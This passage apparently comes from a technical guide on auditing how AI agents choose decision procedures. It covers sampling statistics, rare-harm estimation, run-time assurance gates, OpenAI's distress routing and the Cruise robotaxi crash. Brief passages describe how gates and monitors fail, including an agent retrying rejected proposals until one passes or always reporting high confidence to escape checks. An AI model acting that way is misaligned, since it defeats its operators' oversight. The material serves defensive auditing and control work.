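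Both thresholds in this cascade apply to a single score. Kramár and colleagues note that a policy that learns when to defer using other features of the request might do better, but would need more training. An operator can add two thresholds to any existing probe.

### The rule of three

Whatever threshold the operator sets, someone has to check the cases that were not passed on. The pharmacy's selector leaves 190,000 requests a month with the quick rule. Leaving them there is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 1,414 are dangerous. An auditor can test this by having a pharmacist review a random sample of these requests, including ones that the quick rule stopped.

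If the true share of dangerous requests is p, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of n cases contains no dangerous ones, the true rate is probably below 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it gives only an upper limit. The exact two-sided intervals used for the earlier tests allow 2.5% on each side, which would change the 3 to 3.7.

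For a rate of 1 in 1,414, the exact calculation requires a sample of 4,235 requests with no dangerous ones. At five minutes per record, a pharmacist would need about 350 hours to review the sample.

A good selector can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the pharmacy, a sample of 4,235 requests has a 65% chance (0.9999⁴²³⁵) of containing no dangerous ones. The other 35% of the time, the sample would contain at least one, and the selector would fail even though its choice was right. Using a larger sample and allowing a few dangerous requests in it reduces this risk while keeping the same 95% confidence.

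| Dangerous requests allowed | Sample size | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,235 | 65% |
| One | About 6,700 | 85% |
| Two | About 8,900 | 94% |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. Someone who reviews 4,235 requests, finds one dangerous request and then extends the sample to 6,700 gives a bad selector two chances to pass. At a true rate of 1 in 1,414, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to almost 8%.

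Passing the test shows that the quick rule is worth using on average, but it doesn't show that patients are safe. At a rate just below 1 in 1,414, the 190,000 monthly requests would include about 134 dangerous ones, and the quick rule would miss about 40 of them. A regulator might want evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Reviewers would then have to check about 30,000 requests and find no dangerous ones, and a selector whose true rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass only 5% of the time.

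### Reviewing risky groups more often

Most of the 4,235 reviews would be of requests about things like skin cream, where danger is very unlikely. The auditor can learn more from the same amount of work by using stratified sampling, which means dividing the requests into groups, reviewing a larger share of the risky ones, and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards.

Suppose 9,500 of the 190,000 requests are for medicines with a narrow margin between a safe dose and a harmful one, and these include 18 of the 19 dangerous requests. A random sample of 4,000 from all the requests would contain 0.4 dangerous ones on average. If the auditor instead sampled 2,000 of the narrow-margin requests and 2,000 of the rest, the average would be nearly 4.

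| | Requests | Reviewed | Each reviewed request represents | Found | Estimated dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-margin medicines | 9,500 | 2,000 | 4.75 | 4 | 19 |
| All others | 180,500 | 2,000 | 90.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 190,000 | 4,000 | | 4 | 19 |

The corrected estimate is 19 dangerous requests in 190,000, or 1 in 10,000. Without the correction, the 4 dangerous requests found in 4,000 reviews would suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. The corrected estimate is typically off by about 13 dangerous requests, compared with 30 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 20,000 reviews, five times as many, to be equally precise.

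The result may also lead the operator to change the selector. About 1 in 500 narrow-margin requests is dangerous, well above the break-even rate. Sending all 9,500 to deliberate reasoning would cost about $9,400 a month and prevent about $25,000 of harm.

Stratified sampling doesn't reduce the number of reviews needed to show that the other group is safe. By the rule of three, 2,000 reviews with no dangerous requests show only that the group's rate is probably below 1 in 667, which would allow up to 271 dangerous requests a month. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,414 for that group alone, the auditor still needs 4,235 clean reviews from it. An auditor who relies instead on the belief that skin cream is harmless should state that belief as an assumption.

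### Why deliberate reasoning can't be the answer key

The agent's own deliberate procedure could review the sample much more cheaply, at $1.00 per request, but it misses 2% of dangerous requests. Of the 200 dangerous requests with the warning feature, it would label four as safe. If the quick rule had stopped one of those four, the audit would record a false alarm. The deliberate procedure would appear to miss nothing, because the audit would be comparing it with itself.

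The auditor could correct for the 2% if it applied equally to every kind of danger, but both procedures may miss the same requests, for instance because the hospital's antibiotic was never added to the medicines list they both use. If deliberate reasoning missed half of the dangerous requests left with the quick rule, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would look like 1 in 2,000, and a selector that should fail could pass.

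False alarms distort the result in the other direction. If deliberate reasoning wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe requests, a sample of 4,235 would contain, on average, about four false alarms and less than half of one real danger, so the selector would almost always fail.

A stage that uses more compute can be just as fallible. In the Gemini filter, Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks, the same share as the probe. Kramár and colleagues relied on labels from security experts for these attacks. If they had used Flash's verdicts as the right answers, Flash would have had a perfect score.

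Deliberate reasoning can still help to find cases. A pharmacist could review everything it flags and a random sample of what it doesn't flag. The random sample is the only way to find the dangers that deliberate reasoning missed.

### Estimating outcomes too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to find in a sample of practical size. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often small language models would produce a particular token when given random text. The true rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually find nothing.

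One approach was importance sampling, which works like the pharmacist's weighted sample. A program searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then gives each result a weight:

weight = chance of the input under normal conditions ÷ chance of the input in the search

The other approach can estimate how often an output occurs without observing that output. The most successful version runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits each set of internal activations into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the output. The estimate assumes that the two parts vary independently.

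Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using the true rates, which an auditor wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no example and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method usually overestimated the rate.

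Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a chance of 1 in a million equals six successive chances of 1 in 10. The method starts with many sets of activations and keeps those closest to producing the output. It makes varied copies of these and repeats the process, then multiplies the shares that survived each round to estimate the probability. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method matched or beat the others. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it mostly overestimated, which a safety auditor will often prefer.

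These experiments used models with one to four layers and single-token outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often larger models give a harmful response to a particular request. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

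To reduce the number of runs, Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to create a version that misbehaves more often. They sample from that version and weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's activations and probabilities, so an outside auditor usually can't apply it to a commercial model.

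With that access, an auditor could estimate how often the pharmacy agent would approve a particular dangerous prescription. The estimate might not apply to similar records, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. It also wouldn't show how many dangerous prescriptions the selector leaves to the quick rule. Counting those still requires a pharmacist's review.

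Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between requests. They measure the chance of a bad response for each request in a small test set, then use the ten highest chances to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main tests of worst-case misuse, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests.

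## Overriding the agent with fixed rules and verified switches

How well a threshold learned from data protects patients depends on the sample used to set it. In some cases, an operator can avoid this dependence with a fixed rule that overrides the agent regardless of its estimates or preferences. Control engineers have used such overrides since the 1990s and have worked out the conditions under which they guarantee safety.

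### A capable controller with a simple backup

The software that performs best is often too complex to verify. In 2001, Lui Sha explained how engineers can still use it safely through the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple, verifiable controller, and a small switch. The switch lets the capable controller operate only while the simple one could still take over safely.

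*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items. A checker then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or makes a mistake, the slow one sorts the list, so the final result is always correct, whatever bugs the fast program has.

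A sorted list is easy to check, but engineers often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. The Simplex switch therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. It rejects the command if recovery would be impossible and otherwise allows it, even if the command is a poor one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

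A simple backup is more useful than several complex ones. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, includes a model in which a program of fixed complexity works with probability e^(−1/E), where E is the development effort. If E is 10, one program works 90% of the time. If three teams split that effort equally, each of their programs works 74% of the time, and a majority vote is right only 83% of the time, even if the programs fail independently. An operator who has three language models vote on a prescription doesn't have to split development effort among them, but nobody has verified any of the three, and they may all make the same mistake.

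### Switching while the brakes can still stop the car

The switch has to act before the system reaches a dangerous state. Foo compares this to a car approaching a wall, where braking at the last moment is too late.

Suppose the car is traveling at 20 meters per second, and its brakes can reduce that by 5 meters per second every second. The switch checks the distance to the wall every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond. Up to half a second can therefore pass between the last successful check and the start of braking. During that time, the unverified controller might accelerate by up to 2 meters per second every second. The switch should let it continue only if

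distance > v × t + a × t²/2 + (v + a × t)²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, t the delay, a the maximum acceleration and b the braking strength. The car can travel 10.25 meters before the brakes respond and another 44.1 meters while stopping, so it needs 54.35 meters. A switch that ignored the delay would wait until the car was 40 meters from the wall to brake, and the car could hit the wall at about 12 meters per second.

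The proof that the correct switch works is short. If the car passes a check, it has enough room to stop even if it fails the next one. If it passes the next one, the same argument applies. The proof relies on only one fact about the unverified controller, its maximum acceleration, so the controller can be as complex as its designers like.

But the proof also relies on the figure for the brakes. If rain reduces b from 5 to 3, the car needs almost 84 meters. A switch still set for 54.35 meters could let it hit the wall at about 13 meters per second, even though the proof is correct. An auditor therefore has to check the measurements as well as the mathematics.

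For more complicated machines, engineers calculate a recovery region, a set of states from which the simple controller can return the machine to normal without exceeding any limit. The switch acts at the edge of this region. Foo notes that chemical plants often lack a precise model, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment. The guarantee then depends on the quality of those experiments.

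In the pharmacy, the switch has to act before the medicine leaves the building, while the agent can still fall back on holding the request. A hold is useless once the patient has taken the tablets.

### Shields and the aviation standard

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They wrote safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. An algorithm then turned the rules into a shield, which monitors the learner's actions and corrects those that would break a rule.

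A rule for the pharmacy might be: "After a new medicine that interacts with warfarin, supply no warfarin until the record shows a later clotting test." The shield only needs to track whether a test is still due. While one is, the shield removes "approve" from the agent's options. A real rule would also have to depend on the test result.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that a shield should interfere only when the system would otherwise be certain to break the rule. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The shield works regardless of how the learner makes its choices, but someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

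Aviation has a standard for this kind of protection, which is called run-time assurance. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft of the standard's current edition, which some of them helped to write. One component checks incoming data before a monitor uses it to detect misbehavior, a switch changes control, and a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. All of these must meet the level of assurance that the unverified function's job requires, even when that job is safety-critical.

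The draft also has a coverage rule. Every condition in which the unverified function operates must have a monitor that can detect its misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. An auditor can apply the same rule to the pharmacy.

| Request | Can the monitor detect the danger? | Is a hold safe? | What the operator has to do |
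|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, with the antibiotic on the medicines list | Yes | Yes, for a short time | Make sure someone resolves the hold quickly |
| Warfarin, with the antibiotic only in a hospital letter | Only if it reads the letter | Yes, for a short time | Add the letter to the monitor's inputs, or have a pharmacist review warfarin requests |
| Heart medicine, for a patient who has run out | Yes | No | Provide another fallback, such as an on-call pharmacist |

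The published edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), allows a person to act as the recovery function. It also lets developers upgrade the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval. This would help operators of AI agents, who often replace their models.

### What a gate can guarantee for an AI agent

Several designs from 2026 adapt these ideas to AI agents. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering work, uses a rules engine to choose between learned agents and verified software such as solvers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgment that a change is sensible remains probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says it is an open question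 how to adapt such methods to language models, which fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a gate's guarantee holds for any agent. The agent must have no way to act except through the gate, and the operator needs a safety case for the fallback. Before each step, the gate determines which actions it will permit. If the agent proposes anything else, the fallback takes over. The chance of breaking the safety rule during the whole run is then at most

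Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the chance that the true situation is ever outside the range the gate considers possible. Each ε is the chance that, at one of the T steps, the gate permits an action that isn't safe in every situation in that range. η is the chance that the safety case fails, for instance because the fallback doesn't work as expected. If the gate applies a correct fixed calculation, every ε is zero. The formula has no term for the agent, so an operator can replace the model without repeating the safety argument. A worse model would trigger the fallback more often but wouldn't raise the limit.

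Testing each proposal separately doesn't give this guarantee. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and the agent tries again after each rejection. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After 50 attempts it is about 92%. Waiving the check when the agent reports high confidence is even worse, because an agent that always reports high confidence would never be checked.

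Wan and colleagues also proved a limit on what any gate can do with incomplete information:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose an action is safe for one patient and dangerous for another. The gate's risk of permitting something unsafe for the second patient is α, and its chance of blocking the action for the first is β. The third quantity, δ, measures how well the available information distinguishes the two patients, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If two warfarin patients have identical records but one is taking an unrecorded antibiotic, δ is 0, so a gate that approves the safe request 95% of the time also approves the dangerous one 95% of the time. The operator can hold both requests, find an action that is safe for both patients, or collect more information, for example by asking every warfarin patient about new medicines.

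| Method | What the proof establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The simple controller can always recover, whatever the capable one does | The model of the machine, the measurements and the delays are right, and the capable controller can't interfere with the switch or the backup |
| Shielding | The agent never breaks the written rule | The rule covers what matters, and the model of the environment is right |
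| Wan and colleagues' gate | The chance of breaking the rule stays below a stated limit, whatever the agent proposes | The agent can't bypass the gate, and the three kinds of risk in the formula are no larger than stated |

### OpenAI's override for people in distress

An override can also force a choice of procedure without any proof to support it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. This fixed rule depended on a detector that could be wrong.

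Later that month, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that a test was under way, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). ChatGPT switched models for individual messages and would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported complaints that ChatGPT didn't announce the switch, and described one user's technical review, which found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model.

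Some false alarms are unavoidable when dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so 96% of the switches would be mistakes. That may be acceptable if the second model is at least as helpful, but users can't report mistaken switches they don't notice.

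On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed which model received these messages. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an updated version of the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT would therefore send these messages to Instant, which answered sooner, if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model.

OpenAI's published figures measure the effect of updating Instant, not the effect of routing. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of Instant. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the share of responses without prohibited content rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI also estimated that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80% across several areas. The addendum reports no paired test against the reasoning model, so it doesn't show whether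 the updated Instant matched it.

OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026 and did not state in its release notes through 28 May which model now receives these messages. According to OpenAI's help page, the override still existed in October 2026, but the published description of the override was less specific than a year earlier. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates for recognizing risk that emerges over time, which a detector could miss if it judged each message alone.

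### A fallback that did the harm

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published a redacted version of Exponent's report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses that version to reconstruct the events.

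| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, and immediate braking would still prevent a collision |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance connects while it is still moving |
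| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response to a collision based on characteristics such as the point of impact and apparent severity. The vehicle would often pull out of traffic, but in other cases it would stay where it was. Pulling over was a standard safety maneuver, but the software used it when any movement was dangerous. Cruise also cites a mapping error as a contributing factor, since the software failed to recognize that the vehicle was already in the outermost lane.

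Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, but the vehicle based its choice of fallback on its own incorrect model of the scene. A camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the collision. The vehicle stopped when it did because her body caused a wheel to slip, and this simple signal, which required no understanding of the scene, triggered a separate safety mode. Otherwise the vehicle might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

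Koopman argues that the vehicle should have waited briefly for remote assistance, and that no vehicle should move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person. Staying stopped also has risks. Stranded Cruise vehicles had previously blocked traffic and emergency responders, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design.

Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise, this was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. By the rule of three, 5 million miles without an event show only that the rate is probably below one per 1.7 million miles. So an auditor should have the operator trigger each fallback on purpose,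 in simulation or a test copy of the system, including in situations where it would do harm.

### Dangers nobody has described

Even a perfect switch protects only against dangers that someone has written into its rules. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody designing an AI agent can list every way it might fail, so a single layer of enforcement is inadequate.

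Suppose the pharmacy writes a list of dangerous drug combinations that covers 150 of the 200 dangerous requests with the warning feature. A fixed rule holds all 150, including three that deliberate reasoning would have missed, and so prevents $15,000 of harm a month. If each wrong hold costs $60, the rule saves money only if it wrongly holds fewer than 250 safe requests a month, or 2.6% of the safe requests with the feature. A broadly written list could easily cost more than it saves.

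The rule misses the other 50 dangerous requests with the feature, and it also misses the 19 without the feature unless they match the list. The operator can add a combination to the list after an incident, but that is too late for the patient in that incident. The agent still needs to handle the requests the rule misses carefully, and a pharmacist still needs to sample them regularly.

### What to record about each choice

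A record can mislead investigators if it ends too soon. Luu's notes show that the first two videos the robotaxi transmitted, which lasted 3 and 14 seconds, didn't include the dragging. Cruise's 12:53 a.m. press statement didn't mention it either. The 45-second video that showed the dragging became available at 2:14 a.m. Koopman also found no mention of a systematic procedure for preserving evidence such as the vehicle's configuration and the communication logs.

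For an agent, the record of each choice should contain the following.

| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The request and all the information available to the selector, with the time each item arrived | Judge the choice by what the selector could have used |
| The versions of the rules, selector, models and instructions, and all settings | Rerun the choice |
| The feature values, scores and thresholds | See how close the choice was and which input was wrong |
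| The procedures available, the budget left and any usage limit in force | Find cases that lost careful handling for lack of money |
| The procedure selected, the one that ran, and the rule behind any override | Identify which selector made the final choice |
| Every proposal the gate rejected, with the reason | Find agents that retry until something passes |
| The final action and everything the fallback did until someone closed the case | Detect harm that occurred after the switch |
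| Any notice to the user, and any later outcome or expert review | Check disclosure and find missed dangers |

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, shows how to record rejections. A separate evaluator checks each proposed action and explains the first test it fails.

The EU's 2024 AI Act has a more general requirement in Article 12, that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The Act doesn't specifically require a record of which decision procedure an agent used, so a compliant log may not contain everything in the table.

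The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an auditor should check the dates in the current text of the Act.
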